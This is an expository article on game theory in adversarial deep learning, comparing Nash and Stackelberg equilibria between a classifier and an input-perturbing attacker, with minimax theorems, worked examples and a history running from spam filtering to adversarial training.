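# Simultaneous and sequential games in adversarial deep learning, and what a Nash equilibrium requires

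## What are the two games between a classifier and an attacker?

Adversarial deep learning is the study of how attackers can mislead a neural network by manipulating its inputs, and how to train networks to resist this. A central topic is adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost the same as ordinary ones but that a network labels wrongly. For example, an attacker can take a photograph that the network recognises, change the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and get a wrong label, sometimes one the attacker chose.

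The learner (whoever trains the network) and the attacker have opposed aims, and the best choice for each depends on what the other does. For about two decades, researchers have therefore used game theory to ask whether a best defence exists and what it would look like. They have studied two different games. In the simultaneous game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and a solution is a Nash equilibrium. In the sequential game, one side commits and the other responds, and a solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The two games can have different solutions even when the players, options and payoffs are identical, so a claim about "the optimal defence" is unclear unless it specifies the game.

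### Attack radius, adversarial risk and adversarial training

A neural network has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Given an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, the network computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad that output is when the true label is y. Ordinary training is a search for the θ that minimises E[L(θ, x, y)], where E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data distribution.

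People usually care about the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It is awkward to train on because it is flat except where it jumps, so its slope doesn't show which way to move θ. In practice the learner minimises a continuous surrogate loss, most commonly cross-entropy. Another surrogate is the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the true label, which is negative exactly when the network is right.

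An attacker adds a shift δ to the input, subject to a size limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is called the attack radius. Most work measures size by the largest change to any single coordinate, so no pixel value changes by more than ε. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) set ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The limit is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which did much to establish this set-up for deep networks, called for richer notions of similarity.

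The adversarial risk of a network is its average loss when the attacker replaces every input by the worst one within the attack radius:

R(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training is the choice of parameters that makes this quantity as small as possible:

min over θ of R(θ) = min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For a fixed network θ and a fixed pair (x, y), the inner maximum finds the allowed shift that gives the highest loss, which is the problem of attacking a given network. E averages that loss over the data, and the outer minimum finds the network with the lowest average. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that many earlier attacks and defences were approximate ways of solving one half of this problem or the other. For example, the fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that should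 raise the loss, based on the slope at the original input. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the allowed region, moves the point back to the region's edge. To train, the learner runs such an attack on each training input and then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered version.

Adversarial accuracy measures robustness without a surrogate. It is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point within the attack radius. Under the 0-1 loss, the adversarial risk is one minus the adversarial accuracy, since the worst-case loss on an input is 0 if no allowed shift causes a misclassification and 1 if any does. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their test suite on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10. These figures are upper bounds on adversarial accuracy,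 because an attack may miss a shift that causes a misclassification.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

To turn this into a game one has to say who the players are, which strategies each may choose from, and what each receives for every combination of choices. The learner's strategy space is a set of networks, for instance all parameter settings of one fixed architecture. The attacker's strategy space is the set of rules A that assign to each labelled input a shift A(x, y) no larger than ε. (Gao and colleagues write the rule as a function of x alone, which comes to the same thing as long as no input can carry two different true labels.) The payoff is the expected loss

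J(θ, A) = E[ L(θ, x + A(x, y), y) ],

which the learner wants small and the attacker wants large. Whatever one side gains the other loses, and such a game is zero-sum.

The attacker may choose a separate shift for each input, so the best rule against a known network picks the worst shift for each one, and the largest achievable J(θ, A) equals the adversarial risk R(θ). Minimising adversarial risk, the goal of adversarial training, is therefore the same as choosing θ knowing that the attacker will see it and respond as well as possible.

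A pure strategy is a single network for the learner, or a single rule for altering inputs for the attacker. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The learner's mixed strategy is a randomised classifier, which draws one of several networks at random for each query. When both players mix, they draw independently, and the payoff is the average of J over both draws. A player mixes to leave the opponent without a good reply. A player who already knows the opponent's distribution does not need to randomise, because an average over several replies cannot beat the best of them.

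Matching pennies is the smallest example. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of pure strategies is stable. Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the only stable arrangement is for each player to toss a fair coin, and then neither can expect to gain.

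That notion of stability is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. For a network θ₀ and an attack A₀ it amounts to two inequalities, which must hold for every alternative network θ and every alternative attack A:

J(θ₀, A) ≤ J(θ₀, A₀) ≤ J(θ, A₀).

The left-hand one means that no other attack does more damage to θ₀. By the right-hand one, no other network does better against A₀.

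The Stackelberg equilibrium takes its name from a model of competition between two firms, one of which moves first. It is the outcome when a leader commits to its best choice, foreseeing that a follower will see it and respond optimally. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, set the two definitions side by side, and the comparison is instructive because so little changes. With the learner as leader, a pair (θ₁, A₁) is a Stackelberg equilibrium if, for every θ and A,

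J(θ₁, A) ≤ J(θ₁, A₁) ≤ max over A′ of J(θ, A′).

In a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the learner cannot do better by switching to another network while the attack stays fixed. In a Stackelberg equilibrium of the sequential game, the attacker responds to the learner's choice, so each alternative network is judged against the attack that would be designed for it. A switch that helps only by avoiding one particular attack therefore no longer helps. This makes the Stackelberg condition easier to satisfy, and it is why the sequential game has solutions for networks of a fixed size under milder assumptions than the simultaneous game needs.

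General definitions of the Stackelberg equilibrium must also specify which reply the follower chooses when several are equally good for it. In a zero-sum game, this choice doesn't affect the leader's value, because replies that are equally good for the attacker (the follower) are equally bad for the learner (the leader).

### Three orders of play

Gao and colleagues compare three versions of the game on a finite training set, where an attack is a list of altered inputs, one for each original input.

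If the learner moves first, as in adversarial training, it commits to a network, and the attacker then inspects the network and alters each input accordingly. The resulting expected loss is the min-max value, the minimum over θ of the maximum over A of J(θ, A).

When the attacker moves first, it has to fix the altered inputs before any network exists, and the learner then fits the best network it can to those inputs. The expected loss is the max-min value, the maximum over A of the minimum over θ. An optimal attack has to work against the whole class of networks at once. Gao and colleagues call it the optimal universal attack and connect it to the "no-box" setting, in which the attacker has no access to the target network.

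In the simultaneous game, the learner picks a network and the attacker picks an attack, each without knowing the other's choice, though both know the payoff function. A pure Nash equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist, and the usual remedy is to let both sides choose mixed strategies.

The leader in a sequential game can also commit to a mixed strategy, in which case the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Below, "min-max value" and "max-min value" refer to pure strategies unless mixing is mentioned.

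### How the three values compare

Moving second can only help, since the second mover has the information and loses no options. The proof takes two lines. For any particular network θ′ and attack A′,

min over θ of J(θ, A′) ≤ J(θ′, A′) ≤ max over A of J(θ′, A).

The left end does not depend on θ′ and the right end does not depend on A′, so the inequality still holds when we choose A′ to maximize the left end and θ′ to minimize the right end. This gives max-min ≤ min-max, which is called weak duality. If no choice is best but some come arbitrarily close, the same argument works with limits in place of maxima and minima. The duality gap is min-max minus max-min, and it measures how much the order of play matters.

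Suppose now that the simultaneous game has a mixed equilibrium, in which the learner plays a distribution p over networks and the attacker a distribution q over attacks, with expected loss v. Gao and colleagues show that v lies between the two pure values. For the upper bound, let θ₁ be the network that the learner would choose as leader. Against q, playing θ₁ costs the learner at least v, because p was already a best reply to q. But the loss of θ₁ against q is an average of its losses against individual attacks, and none of those exceeds the min-max value. So v is at most the min-max value. The lower bound runs the same way with the roles exchanged. Let A₂ be the attack that the attacker would choose as leader. Against p it earns at most v, and it earns at least the max-min value against every network, hence also on average. In symbols,

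max-min ≤ v ≤ min-max.

A pure Nash equilibrium is the special case in which p and q each put all their weight on one choice. If such an equilibrium (θ₀, A₀) exists, the pure min-max and max-min values are equal. The learner can guarantee a loss no higher than J(θ₀, A₀) by committing to θ₀, and the attacker can guarantee a loss no lower than J(θ₀, A₀) by committing to A₀, so the min-max value is at most the max-min value. Weak duality gives the reverse inequality. Therefore, if the two values differ, no pure Nash equilibrium exists.

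When the two values agree, every Nash equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), states both this and the converse, but the converse is slightly too strong. If the leader in matching pennies commits to a fair coin toss, every reply does equally well, so "always heads" is an optimal response and the pair is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could win every round against "always heads" by dropping the coin toss. However, if the values agree and each side has a choice that would be optimal if it led, those two choices together form a Nash equilibrium. So when the values agree, a learner who finds the best network to commit to has found its half of a Nash equilibrium. Buchanan and colleagues add that the two values usually do not agree in the learning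 problems they consider, which include training one network to generate data and another to judge it.

### A game with two networks and two attacks

In a two-by-two game from Gao and colleagues, all three values differ. Their version has a parameter a between 0 and 1, and setting a = 1/2 makes the arithmetic easy. The learner picks a row to make the entry low, and the attacker picks a column to make it high. The row and column labels are illustrative.

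| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Network 2 | −1 | 0 |

Adding 1 to every entry in the table removes the negative losses without changing either player's preferences. Each entry can then be read as the share of inputs that the network mislabels. Attack 1 fools network 1 on every input and network 2 on none. Attack 2 fools network 1 on half the inputs and network 2 on all of them.

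If the learner commits first, the attacker answers network 1 with attack 1 and network 2 with attack 2. The payoff is 0 in both cases, so the min-max value is 0. If the attacker commits first, the learner answers attack 1 with network 2, for a payoff of −1, and attack 2 with network 1, for a payoff of −1/2. The attacker prefers −1/2, so that is the max-min value. The duality gap is therefore 1/2, and by the test above there is no pure Nash equilibrium. The players' best responses also show this, because they form a cycle. Starting from network 1 and attack 1, the learner switches to network 2, the attacker switches to attack 2, the learner returns to network 1, and the attacker returns to attack 1.

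The cycle stops if both players randomize. Suppose the learner plays network 1 with probability p. Attack 1 then yields −(1 − p) on average and attack 2 yields −p/2. The attacker will pick whichever is higher, so the learner does best to make them equal by setting p = 2/3, and both attacks then yield −1/3. Similarly, if the attacker plays attack 1 with probability 1/3, both networks have an average loss of −1/3, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium with value −1/3, strictly between −1/2 and 0.

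A learner who commits to a single network mislabels every input, one who moves last mislabels half, and one who draws network 1 two times out of three mislabels two thirds. Randomising therefore recovers part of what the learner loses by moving first, but only if the attacker doesn't know which network was drawn. The attacker can know the probabilities in advance, because both attacks do equally well against them.

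### From spam filters to deep networks

Game-theoretic work on attacks on classifiers began with spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a spam filter and a spammer who alters messages to get past it. Gao and colleagues describe this work as a simultaneous game, and the 2004 paper gives some support for that description. It defines a Nash equilibrium in which each side has its own payoff, including costs for altering messages, so the game is not zero-sum. It also states a theorem that an equilibrium exists in one special case, where turning one message into another either costs a single unit or is impossible.

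But Dalvi and colleagues then set the equilibrium approach aside. The number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features in a message, which makes equilibria intractable to compute in general, and they thought it highly unrealistic to assume an opponent who plays optimally. They left open whether equilibria exist in general. Instead, they analysed and tested a sequence of turns. The filter starts out unaware of any spammer. The spammer, who knows the filter, makes the least burdensome changes that will get each message through. The filter then works out the best response to the altered mail. The play is sequential because each player reacts to a move already made, but it is not quite a Stackelberg game, because neither side foresees the reply to its own move.

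The experiments show the advantage of moving last. One test collection held 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy missed only 93, but the spammer did not expect the filter to adapt, and the filter was given the spammer's exact costs.

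Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep taking turns, with the spammer treating each new filter as an ordinary one. Play never settled, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values. The spammer would add words typical of innocent mail, the filter would learn to associate those words with spam, the spammer would drop them, and after a while they would look innocent again. This cycle is much like the one in the two-by-two table.

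In later work on these games, which came to be called prediction games, each side still adapts to the other. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, describes an adversary who changes strategy to escape the current classifier and a data miner who then updates the classifier. According to Gao and colleagues, researchers in this period formulated both simultaneous and Stackelberg games, mostly for linear classifiers and with spam filtering as the main application. A more recent example is *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), in which the leader publishes a prediction rule and the follower, having seen it, chooses the conditions in which the rule will operate. The follower may have its own aims, such as pushing the predictions as high as possible, and need not want the leader to fail.

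The decisive step for deep networks was the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues. They presented it as robust optimisation, which means optimising against the worst case, and traced that approach to the statistician Abraham Wald. The formula can be stated without referring to equilibria. Others later described it in game-theoretic terms, but they did not agree on which terms to use. Most of the game-theoretic papers on deep networks that Gao and colleagues review treat the game as simultaneous. Jin and colleagues objected in 2020 that adversarial training is sequential in its standard formulation, since the attacker chooses the perturbation after the learner has picked a classifier. The labels still vary. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026), a survey of uses of game theory in machine learning, places adversarial training among "zero-sum and Nash games" and contrasts these with leader-follower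 models, while Garrido-Merchán treats it as a case of commitment.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the objective with the procedure. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes the two games by how the two sides update. If the attack runs to convergence each time the network changes, the learner is in effect the leader in a sequential game. If both sides update at the same rate, they are playing the simultaneous game, which has a different solution. The min-max formula is less open to dispute because its maximum is inside its minimum, so the attack depends on θ and the learner moves first.

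## Why can the simultaneous game have no Nash equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game requires that the min-max and max-min values agree and that each side has a choice attaining the common value. Either requirement can fail when the players have infinitely many options, as a learner who sets real-valued weights does. Since 1928, mathematicians have worked out conditions on the strategy spaces and the payoff that rule out both failures. Networks of a fixed size meet only some of these conditions, and which ones they meet depends on the loss and the data. One well-known non-existence result also depends on whether the payoff includes a penalty for attacking.

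### What the existence theorems assume

John von Neumann proved the first theorem of this kind. Suppose that each player has finitely many pure strategies, and let J(p, q) be the expected loss when the learner draws a network from a distribution p and the attacker draws an attack from a distribution q. Then

max over q of min over p of J(p, q) = min over p of max over q of J(p, q).

Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, interprets the two sides of the minimax equation as two orders of play. The attacker commits to a distribution first on the left side, and the learner does so on the right. Because the two sides are equal, mixing removes the advantage of moving second. In a finite game, each player also has a best distribution, and these two distributions form a Nash equilibrium. This is why the game with two networks and two attacks had a mixed equilibrium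 even though its best responses cycled.

Von Neumann's result was more general and does not require probabilities. Each player picks a point from a compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Mixed strategies are one way to meet these conditions. Distributions form a convex set because an equal blend of two distributions is another distribution. The expected loss of the blend is the average of the two expected losses, which meets the condition on the payoff.

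A set whose members are each described by finitely many numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both endpoints, but not if it leaves out 0. The positive integers are not compact because they are unbounded. Without compactness, a player might keep finding slightly better choices without reaching a best one. In a compact set, some subsequence of those choices converges to a member of the set. If the payoff is continuous, the payoff at that member is the limit of the payoffs along the subsequence.

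Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the existence result to infinite games. If every player's set of pure strategies is compact and every payoff is continuous, a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies exists, for any number of players and whether or not the game is zero-sum. For each pair of distributions (p, q), the proof collects all pairs (p′, q′) in which p′ is a best reply to q and q′ is a best reply to p. Such pairs exist because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. They form a convex set because a blend of two equally good replies is just as good. If some pairs converge, and a best reply to each converges too, the limiting reply is a best reply to the limiting pair. A fixed-point theorem then implies that some pair is a best reply to itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

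*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) relaxes von Neumann's conditions on the payoff. Both strategy sets must be convex, and at least one must be compact. The payoff must be quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's choice, and quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's. The min-max and max-min values are then equal, with an infimum or supremum replacing any minimum or maximum that is not attained.

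Quasi-convexity means that, for every level c, the choices with a payoff of at most c form a convex set, so a graph of the payoff may have one valley but not two. Quasi-concavity requires the same of the choices with a payoff of at least c, which allows one hill. Semicontinuity is weaker than continuity because it rules out jumps in only one direction. An upper semicontinuous payoff may jump up at a point but not drop there, so a maximiser whose payoff improves on the way to a point does not lose by reaching it. Lower semicontinuity rules out upward jumps instead, which protects the minimiser in the same way.

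| Theorem | Strategy sets | Payoff | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, finite case | finite | any | an equilibrium in mixed strategies |
| Glicksberg | compact | continuous | an equilibrium in mixed strategies |
| Sion | convex, at least one compact | one valley for the minimiser, one hill for the maximiser, semicontinuous in each | equal values, and a pure equilibrium if both sets are compact |

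A simultaneous game can have no Nash equilibrium even if its value is the same whichever player moves first. For example, if the minimiser chooses a number y greater than 0 and at most 1, and its loss is y, the value of the game is 0. But no choice gives a loss of exactly 0, and the minimiser can always do better by choosing a smaller y, so there is no equilibrium.

### Naming the larger number

Without compactness, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In the standard example, two players each name a positive integer and the larger number wins. In Holzman's version, the maximiser wins ties and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

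The game has no equilibrium even if the players can randomise. Suppose the maximiser commits first to a probability distribution over the integers. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the chance of drawing t or more gets arbitrarily close to 0 as t grows, so the minimiser can name a large enough t and almost always win. For example, if the maximiser names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, a minimiser who names 11 loses on average once in 1,024 games. The maximiser therefore cannot guarantee a payoff above 0, and the max-min value is 0. If the minimiser commits first, the same argument gives a min-max value of 1, so the gap between the two values is as large as these payoffs allow.

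The game has a Nash equilibrium if the maximiser may also name infinity, because that choice always wins and both values are then 1.

A game between an attacker and a classifier can also lack a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the attacker can move one input, whose true label is "positive", to any point above 0 and up to 1. The learner picks a threshold t from the same range, and the classifier labels points at or above t as positive. The attacker wins if the input ends up below t, so each side tries to pick the smaller number, and the game has no value even in mixed strategies. If the learner may also choose t = 0, the classifier correctly labels every point the attacker can reach, and the min-max and max-min values are both 0.

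Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, proved that the minimax and maximin values of a win-lose game agree whenever there is a limit on the size of the triangular sub-tables in its payoff table. A triangular table has 1s on one side of the diagonal and 0s on the other. Holzman sharpened the result by proving that the two values agree in a win-lose game and in every smaller game made by deleting strategies from it exactly when none of these games is equivalent to the larger number game, in which each player names a number and the larger one wins. These conditions concern patterns in the payoff table instead of compactness and continuity. They are still hard for classifiers to meet, since even thresholds on a line produce an infinite triangular table.

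### A game on a square with no value

Compact strategy sets are not enough if the payoff jumps. The classic demonstration is the Sion–Wolfe game of 1957. The maximiser picks x and the minimiser picks y, both from 0 to 1 inclusive. The payoff is

- −1 if y lies strictly between x and x + 1/2,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- 1 otherwise.

*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) restates that, in mixed strategies, the game's max-min value is 1/3 and its min-max value is 3/7. Both values can be checked by hand.

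The maximiser can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/3 by playing x = 0 with probability 1/3 and x = 1 with probability 2/3. If the minimiser picks y strictly between 0 and 1/2, y beats x = 0 and loses to x = 1, so the maximiser's average payoff is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. Picking y = 1 loses to x = 0 and draws with x = 1, which also gives 1/3. Every other y gives the maximiser more.

No distribution guarantees the maximiser a payoff of more than 1/3. A minimiser who knows the maximiser's distribution can play y = 1 with probability 2/3 and y = 1/2 − η, for a small η > 0, with probability 1/3. Against this reply, the expected payoff from any x is at most 1/3 unless 1/2 − η ≤ x < 1/2. As η shrinks, the probability that any fixed distribution assigns to this interval goes to zero, so the minimiser can push the payoff as close to 1/3 as desired.

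This reply works only because the minimiser moves second and can fit η to the distribution. If the minimiser commits to a single η first, the maximiser can choose an x in the sliver and earn 1. When moving first, the minimiser does best by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so that the maximiser can earn at most 3/7 on average.

So both players want to be as close as possible to 1/2 without reaching it, as in the number-naming game. They can choose 1/2 itself, but it can be worse for them than the points just below it. Against y = 1, the maximiser earns 1 for every x just below 1/2 but 0 at x = 1/2, a drop that upper semicontinuity would rule out. Against x = 0, the minimiser holds the payoff to −1 for every y just below 1/2 but only to 0 at y = 1/2, a jump that lower semicontinuity would rule out.

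Mixed strategies can restore an equilibrium in some games with discontinuous payoffs. In an example from Sion, both players again choose a number from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the maximiser plays below 1/2 and the minimiser plays 0, or if the maximiser plays 1/2 or above and the minimiser plays 1. Otherwise it is 1. All the conditions of the theorem hold except upper semicontinuity at a single point, but the pure max-min value is 0 and the pure min-max value is 1. If each player instead chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, neither can do better than 1/2 by changing strategy, so a mixed equilibrium exists.

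A small change to the Sion–Wolfe game also removes the failure. Aspect and Ewerhart moved the second line of jumps from y = x + 1/2 to y = x + α. The game then has a value of 1/3 for every α between 1/2 and 1, and of 1/2 for every α between 1/3 and 1/2. The maximin and minimax values differ only at α = 1/2.

They also restricted both players to an evenly spaced grid, which makes the game finite, so it must have a value. That value is 2/5 when the grid has an even number of steps, however fine it is, and 3/7 when the number is odd. Slight adjustments to the payoff near the jump can change the 3/7 to 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2, which is higher than both values of the original game.

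A computer stores weights and pixel values with limited precision, so any game between real networks and real attacks is finite and, by von Neumann's theorem, has a mixed equilibrium. But if the payoff function is discontinuous, the value of the finite game can depend on how the numbers were rounded.

### How networks break the conditions

Sion's theorem is attractive for deep learning because it would guarantee an equilibrium with a single network and a single attack. It doesn't apply to neural networks, mainly because they don't meet its convexity requirement.

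The functions that networks of a fixed size can compute do not form a convex set. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden ReLU unit can compute max(x, 0) or max(−x, 0). Their average, |x|/2, slopes on both sides of zero, but a network with one hidden ReLU unit is always flat on one side. In general, averaging the outputs of two networks takes a network about twice as wide.

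Averaging two networks' weights keeps the size fixed, but the resulting network can behave like neither original. Suppose a network with two hidden units computes max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which equals x, and labels an input by the sign of the output. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function, but each weight has the opposite sign to its counterpart in the first. The averaged weights are all 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input and cannot separate positive from negative numbers, which both originals do perfectly. Its loss is therefore higher than that of either original, so the loss is not quasi-convex in the weights.

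The equilibrium condition can also fail on the attacker's side, which is enough to rule out a pure equilibrium. Suppose the only training input is the number 0, labeled "positive", and the attacker may shift it to any point from −1 to 1. The network has the score 0.6 − |x − c|, which two ReLU units can compute, and labels x positive if the score is above 0. Training adjusts only c, between −1 and 1. The learner is therefore placing a window of width 1.2 centered at c, and the network is right if the shifted input lands inside it.

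If the learner commits to a window, the attacker moves the input to whichever end of the range is farther from c. That end is at least 1 away, so the network errs. If the attacker commits to a shift, the learner centres the window on it and the network is right. The min-max value is therefore 1 and the max-min value 0 under the 0-1 loss, and they are 0.4 and −0.6 under the margin loss. Because the two values differ under both losses, there is no pure equilibrium in either case. This holds even though both strategy sets are convex and compact and the margin loss is continuous and convex in c, because the margin loss peaks at both ends of the attacker's range and so is not concave in the shift.

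Randomising helps here too. If the learner picks c = −0.5 or c = 0.5 with equal probability, the two overlapping windows cover the whole range, so no shift succeeds more than half the time. If the attacker picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the attack succeeds at least half the time, because no window contains both points. The mixed value under the 0-1 loss is therefore 1/2.

Compactness is easier to arrange. If weights may grow without limit, a best network need not exist. For instance, once a network classifies every attacked training input correctly, scaling up its scores keeps lowering the cross-entropy towards 0 without reaching it. Gao and colleagues avoid this by confining every parameter to an interval from −E to E. The attacker's set is compact if there are finitely many training inputs, since an attack is then a finite list of bounded shifts. With a continuous range of inputs,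 the set is not compact if the distance between two rules is, as usual, their largest difference at any input. For example, a sequence of rules can shift the input by +ε and −ε on alternating slices, with slices half as wide in each successive rule. Any two of these rules differ by 2ε somewhere, so no subsequence converges.

The remaining condition is continuity, which the surrogate losses satisfy but the 0-1 loss does not. If a tie between two labels counts as an error, the 0-1 loss is upper semicontinuous, as the attacker needs to maximise it. It is not lower semicontinuous, as the learner needs to minimise it, because a network can tie on an input that networks with almost the same weights classify correctly. If ties count as correct, the learner has the property it needs and the attacker does not.

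With mixed strategies, however, only one player has to meet the conditions for the game to have a value. By a theorem of Kneser and Fan, included in Sion, it is enough that this player's set is compact and the payoff is semicontinuous in this player's choice. The attacker meets both conditions when the training set is finite and ties count as errors. The mixed game then has a value even under the 0-1 loss, although the learner may only be able to come arbitrarily close to it. Jumps in the 0-1 loss are therefore less damaging than the Sion–Wolfe game might suggest, because the payoff in that game lacks the required semicontinuity for both players.

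### A non-existence theorem for attackers who pay to attack

The window game shows that a pure equilibrium can fail to exist, but it restricts the learner to an artificial family of networks. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues asked whether a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack can ever be in equilibrium when the learner is almost unrestricted.

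The game has two labels, positive and negative. The learner may choose any continuous score function g, however complex. The classifier labels x by the sign of g(x), and a score of exactly 0 counts as an error for either label. Each label occurs with positive probability in every region of the input space, so some positive inputs look like typical negative ones and vice versa. The attacker picks one rule for moving positive inputs and one for moving negative inputs, with no move longer than the attack radius ε.

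Pinot and colleagues also penalize the attacker by subtracting λ times a penalty from the expected 0-1 loss, where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the attacker moves at all, and it represents a limit on the number of queries. The norm penalty is the average distance moved. The learner cannot influence either penalty, so neither affects the choice of classifier against a given attack.

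The attacker's best reply to a classifier follows from sorting the inputs into three groups:

- If the classifier already mislabels an input, the attacker gains nothing by moving it and leaves it alone.
- If the classifier is right about an input and no point with a different label lies within reach, the attacker leaves that input alone as well.
- If the classifier is right about an input and the attacker can reach the boundary, moving it is worthwhile. Under the mass penalty the gain is 1 − λ wherever on the wrong side the input lands. Under the norm penalty the attacker moves the input to the nearest point of the boundary and gains 1 − λd, where d is the distance. This is positive because the paper takes ε to be at most 1.

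The learner's best reply to an attack is to give each region the label that is most common there after the attacker has moved the inputs. In any region that the classifier labels positive, positive inputs must therefore be at least as common as negative ones. Otherwise the learner could relabel the region and make fewer errors.

These two replies conflict in a thin strip along the decision boundary, on the side that the classifier labels positive. The attacker moves every positive input in the strip across the boundary, since all of them are close enough to reach it. The strip also contains negative inputs, because these occur everywhere, and the attacker leaves them where they are because the classifier already mislabels them. After the attack, the strip contains only negative inputs, all of which the classifier labels positive. The learner would do better to relabel the strip, which shifts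 the boundary. The attacker would then respond to the new boundary in the same way, so no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument relies on a decision boundary, and a classifier that gives every input the same label has none. Suppose that nine out of ten inputs are positive at every point in the input space. "Always positive" is then the best classifier for the unaltered data, and no attack can change its output, so the attacker's best reply is to do nothing. These two strategies form a pure Nash equilibrium despite the penalty. The theorem as stated does not make an exception for this case, which is of little practical interest.

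The assumption that both labels occur everywhere matters more. If the two classes are far enough apart that some classifier correctly labels every point within the attack radius of every input, that classifier has an adversarial risk of 0 under the 0-1 loss. It forms a pure equilibrium with an attack that leaves every input unchanged, because the attacker cannot cause an error and the learner already makes none. Gao and colleagues cite a proof that such classifiers exist for well-separated data. The non-existence theorem therefore applies to problems in which some error is unavoidable even without an attack.

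### What changes when attacking is free

The standard adversarial training objective does not penalize the attacker, and without a penalty the game can have a Nash equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues show this themselves with a one-dimensional example in which each label has its own bell curve, and they call the resulting equilibrium trivial and pathological.

For example, suppose the two labels are equally common, with negative inputs centred on −1, positive inputs centred on 1, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The best classifier for unaltered data puts the boundary at 0 and errs on about 16% of inputs. If the attacker has a radius of 0.5, one best reply is to shift every positive input left by 0.5 and every negative input right by 0.5. This centres the curves on 0.5 and −0.5 and raises the error to about 31%. The midpoint between the curves is still 0, so the learner can't gain by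 moving the boundary. Since the attacker is already playing a best reply, the pair is a pure Nash equilibrium.

For a radius of 1 or more, the attacker can shift the two curves so that they coincide. No classifier can then do better than random guessing, and always predicting "positive" forms an equilibrium with this attack, with an error of 50%.

The stability comes from moves that cause no errors. With a radius of 0.5, the attacker moves positive inputs that start between 0.5 and 1 to between 0 and 0.5, where the classifier still labels them correctly. This refills the strip next to the boundary with positive inputs, so the learner keeps labelling the strip positive. An attacker who is penalised for every move does not make these moves. The strip then contains no positive inputs, but about 9% of the negative inputs lie there from the start, so the learner moves the boundary.

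A penalty of any size has this effect, since even a tiny one gives the attacker a reason not to make useless moves. If the penalty is small, the equilibrium strategies of the free game are no longer an exact equilibrium, but for practical purposes they are hard to tell from one. Suppose that λ is 0.001 under the mass penalty and both sides play those strategies. The attacker could gain at most 0.001 by dropping the useless moves, and the learner could gain nothing by changing strategy, so the duality gap is at most 0.001.

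Pinot and colleagues draw stronger conclusions, including that the max-min value is always strictly below the min-max value, so an attack designed to work against all classifiers is always worse than one tailored to its target. The absence of a pure equilibrium does not by itself imply this. The two values could be equal even though one side has no choice that attains them, and the paper does not rule this out. Even where there is a gap, the bell curves show that it can be as small as the penalty.

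The claim that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence also depends on the penalty, because it assumes that a classifier trained against the current best attack always makes a different attack optimal. In the free game with bell curves and a radius of 0.5, the best classifier for the attacked data is the one the learner started with, so the same attack remains optimal. The fast gradient sign method would produce this attack, because it uses the full radius whether or not the move is useful. Even a game without an equilibrium can have a best network for the learner to commit to.

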